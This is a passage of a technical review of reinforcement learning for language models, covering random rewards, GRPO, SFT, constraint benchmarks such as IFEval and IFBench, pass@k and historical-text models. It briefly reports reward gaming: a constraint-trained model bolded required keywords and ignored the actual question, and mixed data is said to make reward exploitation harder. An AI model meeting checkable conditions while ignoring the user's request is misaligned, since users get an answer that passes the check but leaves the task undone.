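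After reinforcement learning, Mistral-Small-24B eventually became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt than the base model was in eight. When both models had up to 128 attempts per problem, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence of new ability, though other researchers dispute what such comparisons show.

### Rewards that carry no information

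Researchers can test whether a model already has an ability by training it with rewards that don't depend on its responses. Such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so a reliable gain must draw on something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues ran this test in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy and faulty rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

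Olmo 3's developers ran the same test as a control for RL-Zero, assigning rewards at random. Scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark they tested. They took this as evidence that they had removed overlapping data, since random rewards might otherwise have brought out memorised solutions.

Random rewards sometimes help, which is surprising because if a coin flip decides each reward, every response is as likely to gain probability as to lose it, and the average effect should be zero. Shao and colleagues suspected that the cause was clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability, often to 20% either way. The upper limit doesn't restrict a token with a probability of 0.9, which can't rise by 20% anyway, but it keeps a token at 0.01 from going above 0.012 in that round. Random updates might therefore favour whatever the model already tends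 to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math included reasoning in code.

Critics say this bias is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy (how widely the model spreads its choices) and doesn't provide a useful learning signal.

Memorisation may also explain the gains from random rewards. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. Remembering a benchmark is a kind of prior ability, but it would not help a model with a new request.

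Memorisation can't explain everything, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on freshly generated arithmetic problems for 500 steps. At an early checkpoint, 34 billion tokens into pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. Near the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% to 82% on average, while random rewards added only 4.3 points. Five billion tokens into midtraining, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, mostly because four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

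That result was unstable. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three. These averages are fairer than the best run, which Mao and colleagues often highlight. Highlighting the best run is misleading here because choosing it requires the answer key, which reintroduces information about correctness.

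In their most revealing experiment, the researchers replaced the question in each training prompt with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Although the rewards were also random, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the researchers removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from random tokens, but in some runs training seems to have strengthened a way of working that the instruction evoked, which is close to the steering explanation.

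A gain from random rewards is good evidence that a model already had the ability, but the absence of a gain is much weaker evidence that it didn't. The OLMo 2 checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained almost nothing from random rewards and nearly 80 points from correct ones, so it must have been close to solving the problems but needed informative feedback to get there. The flat result for Olmo 3 therefore doesn't show that the model learned its mathematics from scratch during RL-Zero. Mao and colleagues also found large gains from random rewards in Olmo 3 7B late in midtraining, on their own easier problems, so the flat result may not hold for every task.

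These results are consistent with both explanations of RLHF's speed being partly right. Random rewards helped mainly when developers had already trained the model on a lot of task-specific data, as the instruction-data explanation would predict. But they rarely helped as much as correct rewards, so the information in the feedback usually contributed to the improvement. All of these tests used mathematics, code or lookup questions, and none measured whether random rewards get a base model to answer ordinary requests.

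### When a model rarely succeeds

Correct rewards have a limit of their own, because GRPO can learn only from a group of responses that contains both successes and failures. If response i earns r_i, its advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update, is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the responses all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn. With eight samples that each succeed with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

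1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Mixed groups in a step of 32 prompts | Responses sampled per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 31.7 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 26.6 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 2.5 | 103 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | One in 39 steps | 10,000 |

A single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.6, while each failure gets about −0.4, so learning can speed up quickly once successes begin to appear. It slows again as the success rate approaches 1, because a rate of 0.99 produces groups with both successes and failures as rarely as a rate of 0.01. This may partly explain why RL-Zero's scores rose fast and then slowly, since once the model masters the easier problems, most of the remaining ones are problems it rarely solves.

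Step counts can obscure how much sampling is needed when successes are rare. Olmo's developers tested active sampling, which discards groups that don't contain both successes and failures and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Every step then has a full batch of useful groups, and training is more stable. But at a success rate of 0.01, the model has to write about 13 times as many responses to fill the batch for each step.

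The limit also shows up in the SimpleRL-Zoo experiments. Mistral-7B did worse as the training problems got harder, and on the hardest set its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B did best when trained on the hardest set and worst on the easiest. After 100 steps, Mistral-Small-24B was about six points more accurate with 32 sampled responses per problem than with eight, and runs with one or four could collapse.

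The starting success rate doesn't fully predict the result of training, however. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems at the start. With correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. Models with the same starting success rate can evidently have differences in their weights that affect how much they improve.

Instructions with several constraints easily run into this limit. If a model meets each of five independent constraints 40% of the time, it meets all five only 1% of the time, so about 8% of its groups are mixed. With just one of those constraints, 98% of its groups would be mixed. Trainers can give partial credit for each constraint met, but two responses that break different constraints may then earn the same reward, which doesn't distinguish their errors.

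Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, get around this by changing the instruction. Their method, Hindsight instruction Replay, takes a failed response, deletes the constraints it broke from the prompt and rewards the response for meeting the rest. If a model was asked for two paragraphs in capital letters without commas but used commas, the method counts the response as a success at writing two paragraphs in capitals. The model also trains on the original prompt, where the same response counts as a failure, so it can learn which part of the instruction made the difference. For each prompt, the method samples six responses and replays two. Selection favors varied failures early in training and failures that met most of the constraints later.

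The experiments used about 16,000 prompts, most with more than five constraints. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's IFEval score rose from 71.2 to 83.6, compared with 77.6 for reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward and 79.1 with partial credit. Its IFBench score rose from 23.8 to 30.4, compared with 26.6 for partial credit. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which started at 83.4 on IFEval and had less room to improve, the advantage over partial credit on that benchmark was half a point.

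These experiments show that difficulty finding successes was limiting constraint training, because the same models learned more once the method let them learn from their failures. A slow start with ordinary rewards therefore doesn't prove that a model was far from having the ability. Every model tested was already an assistant, so the experiments don't show how the method would work on a base model.

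### Whether SFT helps or gets in the way

SFT is the usual way to make early successes more common, but it can also narrow what a model tries. Zeng and colleagues gave Mistral-Small-24B different amounts of SFT on general instruction data before the same reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its final average was 49.6 with no SFT, 48.2 with ten steps (about 5,000 examples), and 38.9 with 200 steps. In a similar test with SFT on worked mathematics solutions, the model given 100 steps peaked at lower rates of checking and backtracking than the one given none.

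*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on logic puzzles. Reinforcement learning applied directly to Qwen3-8B-Base reached 15.0%, while the same training after SFT reached 53.3%. For the 0.6B version, the figures were 2.8% and 8.4%. The two results are compatible if SFT helps most when the base model rarely succeeds. Mistral-Small-24B could already solve many of the mathematics problems, so it had less need of SFT on that account.

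The kind of SFT matters as well as the amount. The same researchers developed PEAR, which changes how much each token in an SFT example counts. If π is the model in training and μ is the model that wrote the example, the weight on token t is

w_t = γ^(T − t) · ∏_{j > t} π(y_j) / μ(y_j)

where T is the length of the response and γ is slightly below 1. The product is small if the model would be unlikely to write the rest of the example itself. PEAR therefore plays down steps that lead somewhere the model wouldn't go on its own, because reinforcement learning will rarely revisit them. The researchers also limit the ratios so that a few tokens can't dominate.

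In an instruction-following test, Qwen3-0.6B-Base was trained with either ordinary SFT or PEAR, which reweights the SFT examples, and then with GRPO on the constraint data from Olmo 3 RL-Zero. The final IFEval score was 37.3 with ordinary SFT and 57.7 with PEAR. On IFBench, the scores were 16.7 and 29.6. Reweighting the examples before reinforcement learning raised the final IFEval score by about 20 points, so the feedback alone can't determine how quickly and how well a model learns to follow constraints. The IFBench result also suggests that Llama and Qwen failed to improve on that test under the preference reward because of what the reward measured, not because small models can't learn to follow unfamiliar constraints.

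## What longer reinforcement learning adds

The steering explanation predicts an early plateau. This is roughly what happens for answering requests, but scores on exact constraints can keep rising for more than 2,000 steps.

### IFEval and IFBench

IFEval uses 25 kinds of constraint, such as a sentence limit or a ban on commas. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) found that most models had overfitted to those 25, so it introduced IFBench, which adds 58 new constraints to unreleased user prompts, for 300 test items in all. One constraint requires every Nth word to be in French, and another requires two statements for every question. Some models with 2B parameters already scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 scored below 50% on IFBench.

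Unseen constraints matter because a model can learn to pass a familiar check without getting better at interpreting instructions. For example, a model rewarded thousands of times for avoiding commas may learn only that habit. To meet a constraint it wasn't trained on, it has to infer what to do from the wording.

Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 constraints for training. *Olmo 3* combines these with IFEval's own constraints in its reinforcement learning prompts, with up to five per prompt, and rewards a response only if it meets them all. Olmo's IFEval scores therefore partly reflect practice on the test's own constraints, and IFBench is the better test of general skill. IFBench still isn't fully independent of the training constraints, because the same team divided one taxonomy into training and test sets, and both involve skills such as counting and copying.

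### Olmo 3 stage by stage

The Think models reason at length before answering, and the Instruct model answers directly.

| Model and stage | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think, SFT | 77.9 | 30.0 | 43.9 |
| 7B Think, DPO | 75.9 | 28.3 | 50.6 |
| 7B Think, RL | 88.2 | 41.6 | 52.1 |
| 32B Think, SFT | 83.7 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| 32B Think, DPO | 82.3 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| 32B Think, RL for 750 steps | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
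| 32B Think, RL for 2,300 steps (version 3.1) | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| 7B Instruct, SFT | 81.7 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| 7B Instruct, DPO | 82.0 | 29.3 | 43.3 |
| 7B Instruct, RL | 85.8 | 32.3 | 40.9 |

In the Think models, preference training with DPO improved answers to everyday requests but slightly lowered both constraint scores. Reinforcement learning then raised those scores by a wide margin. In a test on the 7B model, after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the version without DPO scored 82.8 on IFEval and the version with it scored 82.3, but the version with DPO still scored higher on AlpacaEval.

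The IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 in version 3.1 solely because the developers continued the same run for another 1,550 steps, making more passes through the same data. Progress slowed only modestly, from about 1.8 points per 100 steps before the extension to 1.3 during it. The developers stopped because they ran out of compute, and they report that performance had not fully levelled off. Other skills improved much less during the extension, by 5.6 points on AIME 2025 and 4.1 on ZebraLogic.

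The 32B model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures part of instruction following, fell instead. It peaked after DPO, before reinforcement learning began, and by step 2,300 had returned to its level after SFT.

The 7B Instruct model gained only 3.8 points on IFEval and 3.0 on IFBench from reinforcement learning. Its training data contained 38,000 constraint prompts, compared with about 30,000 for the Think models, so a lack of practice doesn't explain the small gains. Reasoning before answering probably helps, since a Think model can draft a response, count the sentences and revise it. The two recipes differ in other ways, including the limit on response length, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

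### Training on constraints alone

Mixing chat and other data into the constraint training may do more to delay the trade-off between IFEval and AlpacaEval described earlier than to prevent it. Olmo's developers avoided the trade-off this way with the 7B Think model. The mixed run earned lower training rewards in every domain than the specialised runs, but its test scores were about as good or better. The developers suggest that mixing makes it harder for the model to exploit any one reward. The 32B model also trained on a mixture, but its AlpacaEval score still dropped by about five points between steps 750 and 2,300.

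Pyatkin and colleagues found a larger trade-off in Tülu 3 8B. Preference training had raised its AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5 but its IFBench score only from 20.7 to 25.5. Reinforcement learning on constraints alone then raised IFBench to 44.6 and IFEval from 81.1 to 92.2, but lowered AlpacaEval to 21.3.

The same training had a more extreme result on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which reached 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench but 1.1 on AlpacaEval. Llama showed the reverse under a preference reward. Its chat scores rose sharply while its IFBench score didn't change, so chat quality and precise instruction following can evidently each develop with very little of the other.

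To reduce the damage, the researchers combined the constraint check with a reward model. If V is the reward for meeting constraints and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. A response that breaks every constraint gets no bonus for being well written, while a response that meets the constraints earns more if it also answers the request well. After 1,100 steps, AlpacaEval was back up to 31.6 and IFEval was 86.1. IFBench was only 30, so the model had kept less than a quarter of the gain on unseen constraints, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the instruction-following scores as slightly lower than with constraint rewards alone.

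### Better instruction following or better test-taking

The strongest sign of a real skill is improvement on constraints that the model wasn't trained on. Tülu's score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on IFBench's word constraints and from 13.3 to 36.7 on its sentence constraints. *VerIF* (2025) similarly found that training on five types of constraint improved performance on most of the other types in IFEval.

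However, some of what a model learns is specific to its training data. For example, Pyatkin and colleagues trained one model with limits of 20 to 40 on the number of sentences and tested it with limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test range, and often better. The variety of the training data therefore matters as well as the length of training.

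A high IFEval score is also a poor guide to performance on new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu with GRPO on about 32,000 prompts for which they had found at least one fully correct response. The model scored 89.7 on IFEval, close to the main model's 92.2, but its 30.6 on IFBench was 14 points below the main model's score. DPO on the same prompts reached 79.7 on IFEval and 29.3 on IFBench, so feedback on the model's own responses helped much more with familiar constraints than with new ones.

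GPT-4.1 also rated the overall quality of the model's responses lower after constraint training than before it, when shown each prompt with its constraint removed. Some loss is unavoidable, because a summary whose words must start with successive letters of the alphabet will be a worse summary. But some responses were worse than their constraints required. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords and some highlighted text. The trained model repeatedly printed the keywords in bold and made no attempt at the problem.

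The gain on IFBench seems to reflect real skill at meeting checkable conditions, but a model with that skill can still ignore most of what the user asked for.

### A reward that barely registers constraints

*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) replaced SFT with reinforcement learning on the same kind of data. An embedding model turns the model's response and a reference response into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the reward is the similarity between the two lists. This reward can reflect whether a response is on topic, but a missing comma or ten extra words hardly changes it.

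One paper trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 examples from the Tülu collection. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 0.2 to 8.6, compared with 4.1 for SFT. Its IFEval score rose only from 18.0 to 20.6, compared with 58.4 for SFT, and fell to 13.7 when a larger embedding model supplied the reward. The paper presents its method as better than SFT at instruction following, but here that is true only of answering requests and plainly false of following constraints. The average AlpacaEval response also shrank by more than 95%, so the model had learned to stop, but this did little for its IFEval score.

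The same reward improved constraint following more in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, raising its IFEval score from 42.0 to 53.6, though SFT still did better at 56.7. Applying the similarity reward after SFT worked best for both models, with IFEval scores of 62.7 for Llama and 66.7 for Qwen. This may be because a model that already meets some constraints produces responses closer to the reference in form as well as topic, so the reward can strengthen its constraint following.

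### Recognising a constraint and meeting it

Models often seem to understand a constraint well before they can reliably meet it. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, asked a reasoning model for a poem with a title in double angle brackets, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas. The model listed all three requirements in its reasoning, then wrote 15 sentences with many commas and no title. After training, its reasoning covered much the same points and the poem met every requirement. GPT-4.1 also judged that responses matched the reasoning more closely after training, on IFEval and a second benchmark.

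For training, GPT-4o wrote instructions with up to five constraints, and the researchers built versions that added the constraints one at a time. A response to a prompt that included a constraint counted as an example of meeting it, and a response to the version just before that constraint was added counted as failing it. A classifier trained on these examples scored constraints such as tone, and programs checked the exact ones, so the method used no outside judgement of responses.

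Reinforcement learning that used programs and a classifier to check responses raised the IFEval score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, from 61.7 to 71.7. With the classifier alone, the score was 4.2 points lower, so the programs evidently added something the classifier couldn't, but more than half of the gain remained. The classifier's labels came from how models already responded to constraints, which suggests that much of the improvement came from steering abilities the model already had.

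In Ren and colleagues' runs, rewards rose from about 0.55 to 0.7 by step 200 and then levelled off, for both an ordinary assistant and a reasoning model. This looks like the early plateau that steering predicts, but Olmo's much longer run suggests that the plateau may reflect the limits of Ren's models, reward and data rather than of reinforcement learning itself. Ren and colleagues used smaller models than Olmo and fewer than 14,000 constraint instructions, less than half as many.

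### The pass@k dispute

Longer training could improve scores by making good responses more frequent or by making new ones possible. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 51%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it solves fewer problems when given 256 tries.

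*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions across several model families, sizes and algorithms, and concluded that the base models already contained all of the trained models' reasoning paths. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of this for standard RLVR but argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reported an advantage for trained models at up to 128 attempts, which is also evidence against a fixed limit. *Olmo 3* reported that preference training improved pass@k on AIME at every k up to 32, but 32 attempts are too few to rule out that the earlier model could already reach the same solutions on rare occasions.

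Later comparisons have produced mixed results. In the table below, the results with 1,024 attempts come from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from *Flat-RLVR* (2026), and the last two from *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026).

| Model and test | Attempts | Solved before RL | Solved after RL |
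|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 1,024 | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 1,024 | 23 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Qwen, CodeContests, after training on mathematics and code | 1,024 | 238 of 377 | 228 of 377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, five mathematics tests | 256 | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| 1.7B model | 256 | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| 4B model | 256 | 63.3% | 64.2% |

The net changes are small, and some could be chance. Of the two AIME 2024 questions that Qwen no longer solved, the base model had solved one three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. An unchanged model with a true success rate of one in 1,024 on a question would fail to solve it in 37% of repeats of the test.

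A small net change in the number of problems solved can also hide larger gains and losses. On CodeContests, the trained model solved 12 problems that the base model never did, but failed 22 that the base model had solved. *Flat-RLVR* found that a model trained with ordinary GRPO newly solved 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3%. With the paper's own variant, which favours solutions that are less sensitive to small changes in the weights, the model gained 6.3% and lost 2.8%. Forgetting therefore seems to depend partly on the algorithm.

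A model may also still be able to produce solutions it seems to have lost in training. With the 1.7B model, adding instructions about how to approach the problem brought pass@256 after training back up to 50.8%, almost the base model's 51.2%. Some of the 4B model's apparently wider ability may simply come from finishing more responses within the length limit, since 21.6% of the base model's responses exceeded it, compared with 1.2% after training.

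Faulty reasoning can also produce correct answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. Its proponents argue that the apparent loss of ability after RLVR is an artefact of counting only final answers.

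Nearly all of this evidence concerns mathematics and code. *VerIF*, however, measured pass@k on IFEval for two SFT models before reinforcement learning and found that pass@64 was more than 20% higher than pass@1. Those models could already meet many constraints that they missed on a single attempt, so reinforcement learning could improve their scores a lot just by making them more reliable. This result doesn't show whether training also lets models meet constraints that they would have missed in all 64 attempts.

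### What arrives early and what arrives late

Models learn to answer requests early, mostly through SFT and preference training, and longer reinforcement learning adds little to this ability or even erodes it. They also seem to learn to recognise constraints early, judging by the poem, though that is a single example from a model that had already been through a lot of training. They learn to meet constraints reliably much later, and Olmo's 32B model was still getting better at meeting unfamiliar ones after 2,300 steps.

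Gains late in training are evidence that feedback teaches the model something, but they don't prove that the model has learned a new ability. An IFEval prompt can contain three constraints. If they are independent, raising the success rate on each from 80% to 95% raises the chance of meeting all three from 51% to 86%. A long run could produce large gains on the test by slowly making the model more consistent at things it could already do. Tülu's rise from 7% to 48% on IFBench's word constraints is harder to explain this way, because the model failed almost every time at the start.

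## Changing the pretraining: checkpoints, corpora and a model trained on text from before 1931

Most of the experiments so far did not vary the pretraining of their base models. The most direct way to measure what pretraining contributes is to change it, apply the same later training to each version and compare how quickly they learn. Nobody seems to have published that experiment for RLHF. Several studies do part of it by comparing checkpoints from one pretraining run, models trained on text up to different years, or corpora with and without instruction data.

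### How much information a model still needs

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* makes the bluntest comparison, between pretrained weights and random ones. It defines task complexity as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a target score with access to a model's weights:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights and P_θ is a program that can use them. If the model already does the task well, the program only has to run the model. Otherwise the program must also supply the missing information, as a prompt, training examples or extra weights.

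No algorithm can compute this minimum in general, so the researchers built programs that worked and measured their length. Shorter programs may exist, so all their figures are upper bounds. They tried prompts, fine-tuning on parts of a dataset, and adding weights such as LoRA's, and kept the best score at each program length. Training examples in a program count at their compressed size. The compression uses the model's own predictions, so text the model predicts well adds few bits. Running time adds no bits, so task complexity measures how much information a model lacks rather than how many updates it needs.

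To make training examples for IFEval, the researchers gave Olmo 3 32B Think 15,000 prompts containing IFEval's own kinds of constraint and kept its 37,000 correct answers. Olmo 3 7B reached 68.5% when training started from pretrained weights and at most 26.6% when it started from random weights. The model without pretraining presumably scored that high because even nonsense can satisfy some constraints, such as avoiding commas.

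The pretrained model needed about 2.5 × 10^7 bits, or 3 megabytes, to reach its best score on IFEval. With 10^5 bits, a little under the low estimate for InstructGPT's human rankings, its score was still far below that. The same model needed a fifth as many bits, 5 × 10^6, for its best score on school mathematics. Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2% on the same mathematics test with a program of 4,358 bits, most of which were the script itself. After pretraining, the models seem to have needed little more information to do school mathematics, but more to follow exact constraints. These figures are upper bounds, though, and a short description of IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint might replace many thousands of examples.

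After post-training, programs longer than about 10^4 bits hardly improved the scores. The researchers describe this as post-training collapsing the complexity of the task. But they acknowledge that both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, a 3B model they also tested, had IFEval-type data in their post-training. The finished weights therefore already contained much of what a program would otherwise need to supply.

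The comparison also includes the effects of midtraining, because "pretrained" here means the end of the first stage of pretraining. Some of the drop may therefore have happened before post-training began.

### Reinforcement learning early in pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way and applied GRPO to each until it stopped improving. The GRPO prompts were mathematics problems, and a program checked the final answers.

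Reinforcement learning on a checkpoint pretrained on 4 billion tokens, about 1,900 steps into a run of nearly 24,000, raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. On checkpoints with 10 billion or more tokens of pretraining, it did as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, although it used the final answers but no worked solutions.

The early successes depended partly on the random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve when only the seed changed, and the 18% figure excludes those runs. The corpus also suited the task unusually well. It included FLAN's instruction tasks, and about a fifth of it was mathematics, so the model had trained on about 800 million tokens of mathematics by the 4-billion-token checkpoint. By contrast, Mao and colleagues' OLMo 2 7B checkpoint, pretrained on 34 billion tokens, gained nothing on arithmetic from correct rewards. That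 model was larger and had trained on more text, so the content of the text may explain the difference, though the problems and training settings also differed.

Bansal and colleagues directly tested the effect of the pretraining text using MATH, where the problems are harder and reinforcement learning was less effective. They pretrained a 4B model on the same 50 billion tokens as the original 1B model, and another 1B model on those tokens plus 10 billion more, rich in mathematics and reasoning, from a data mixture released with Olmo 3. The 4B model scored higher than the original 1B model before and after reinforcement learning, but gained no more from it. The 1B model trained on the extra data gained much more than either.

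This is good evidence that pretraining data limits what feedback can achieve, at least in mathematics. Every run continued until it converged, so the results show how far training got but not how fast.

The checkpoints are also relevant to the pass@k dispute. When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a checkpoint, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they applied it after SFT on the same questions, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. SFT had already raised pass@32 a lot, which left less room for reinforcement learning to improve it. Some of the narrowing that other researchers attribute to reinforcement learning may therefore depend on the SFT before it.

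More pretraining on relevant problems doesn't always lead to a larger gain from reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied how many hard problems a model saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning helped most when that exposure was limited, raising pass@128 on even harder problems by more than 22 points. It added only a little when pretraining had already covered much of the material. A small gain from reinforcement learning can therefore mean either that the base model lacked the ability or that it had little left to learn.

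### The same instructions, with text from different years

Mathematics problems are a poor substitute for everyday requests. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the ideal test, because it keeps the instruction data the same and changes the years the pretraining text came from. The researchers wanted models for financial research that contained no information from after a given date, so they used base models trained only on text from before cutoffs ranging from 1999 to 2024. They fine-tuned these models on the same set of about 425,000 prompts and responses, after using GPT-4.1 to screen out anything that depended on knowledge from after 1999.

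An automatic judge compared the results with Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model of similar size.

| Cutoff of the pretraining text | Win rate against Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 12.6% |
| 2005 | 13.2% |
| 2010 | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 16.8% |

Nearly three quarters of the improvement came between the 2005 and 2010 cutoffs, long before ChatGPT, so conversations with chatbots can't explain most of it. One possible cause is the spread of question-and-answer websites in those years. The later models may also have learned more about the test's topics. With roughly 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of a little over one point, so the overall rise is probably real but its timing is uncertain.

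The 1999 model's loss fell steeply in the first steps of fine-tuning and then more slowly. He and his colleagues interpret the early drop as rapid adaptation to the instruction format. They also point out that loss is an imperfect measure of instruction following, but the model later won one in eight comparisons against a chat model pretrained on about 31 times as many tokens. A fast start evidently doesn't require web text from this century. Models with later cutoffs had lower losses at every stage of fine-tuning, which could mean they learned the task faster or just predicted modern English better.

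*DatedGPT* (2026) is a similar family of twelve 1.3B models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, but each is fine-tuned on instructions made from documents from its cutoff year. This keeps later knowledge out of the models, but the pretraining and fine-tuning data change together, so comparing the models can't isolate the effect of either.

### talkie and other historical models

Text from 1999 still includes early web pages, some of them lists of frequently asked questions. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13B model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law.

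For post-training, Levine and colleagues avoided existing instruction datasets, which would have brought in modern knowledge and ideas about how an assistant should behave. They ran SFT on instruction-response pairs made from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then generated prompts that asked for things like summaries, information and conversation, and ran online DPO on talkie's own responses, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge's average rating of talkie's instruction following on held-out prompts rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round of SFT used selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

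talkie shows that a base model can learn to act as an assistant without modern chats or instruction collections in its pretraining. Feedback therefore doesn't depend on developers having put such data in the corpus, although the data may still make it work faster or better. Old books contain plenty of questions with answers and requests with replies, so talkie had ordinary examples to learn from.

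The rise from 2.0 to 3.4 is weaker evidence about speed. Levine and colleagues don't say how many steps or comparisons it took, and the model had already been trained to answer requests through SFT when it scored 2.0. The judge, Claude, was also a modern model, and its preferences affected the result. After reinforcement learning, an earlier 7B version of talkie wrote in listicles, a style unlikely to come from pre-1931 text. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect Claude's preferences.

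Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same architecture and amount of compute. The two did similarly on core tests of language understanding and numeracy, but the twin knew more. Giving both the same post-training would be very close to the ideal experiment. However, the twin appears only as a base model in talkie-lm's list of released models, *talkie 13b*, and Levine and colleagues report no post-training curve for it.

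Even that comparison would not separate the effect of the text's age from the effect of its quality. In controlled tests, models trained on old text transcribed by conventional scanning software learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same text. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

Levine and colleagues did compare vintage and modern models on one kind of adaptation, learning from examples in a prompt. They gave pairs of models with the same architecture a few example Python functions followed by a programming problem, and allowed 100 attempts per problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems, and all their correct solutions were one-line programs or small edits to an example, such as changing a plus sign to a minus to reverse a cipher. The steering explanation predicts this gap, because only the modern models had code in their pretraining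 data.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, kept modern influence out of post-training more strictly. They pretrained TypewriterLM, a 7.24B-parameter model, on text from 1700 to 1913, then fine-tuned it on responses drawn from that text, in which every word had to come from the source passage or a short list of function words. Claude Opus wrote the matching instructions for a set of 1,030 examples, and a fine-tuned copy of TypewriterLM wrote them for a set of 287,860. Fine-tuning took about 970 updates for 15 passes through the small set, and about 4,500 updates on the large one.

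Luo and colleagues also asked TypewriterLM and other historical models, including talkie, to explain events from before their cutoffs. The strict score requires the correct year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed score requires only the detail.

| Model | Strict score, before and after tuning | Relaxed score, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 2.9% → 34.5% | 8.8% → 53.3% |
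| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 0.9% → 3.6% | 6.1% → 20.5% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 0.9% → 6.2% | 6.1% → 20.3% |

The 1,030 examples could have included details of only a small share of the 576 events in TypewriterLM's test, so most of the improvement on the relaxed score must come from knowledge the model already had. Using 280 times as many examples didn't raise that score any further. These results strongly support steering in a model trained on almost no modern text. talkie's larger gain is harder to interpret, because its SFT data included encyclopedias, which may have taught it some of the facts.

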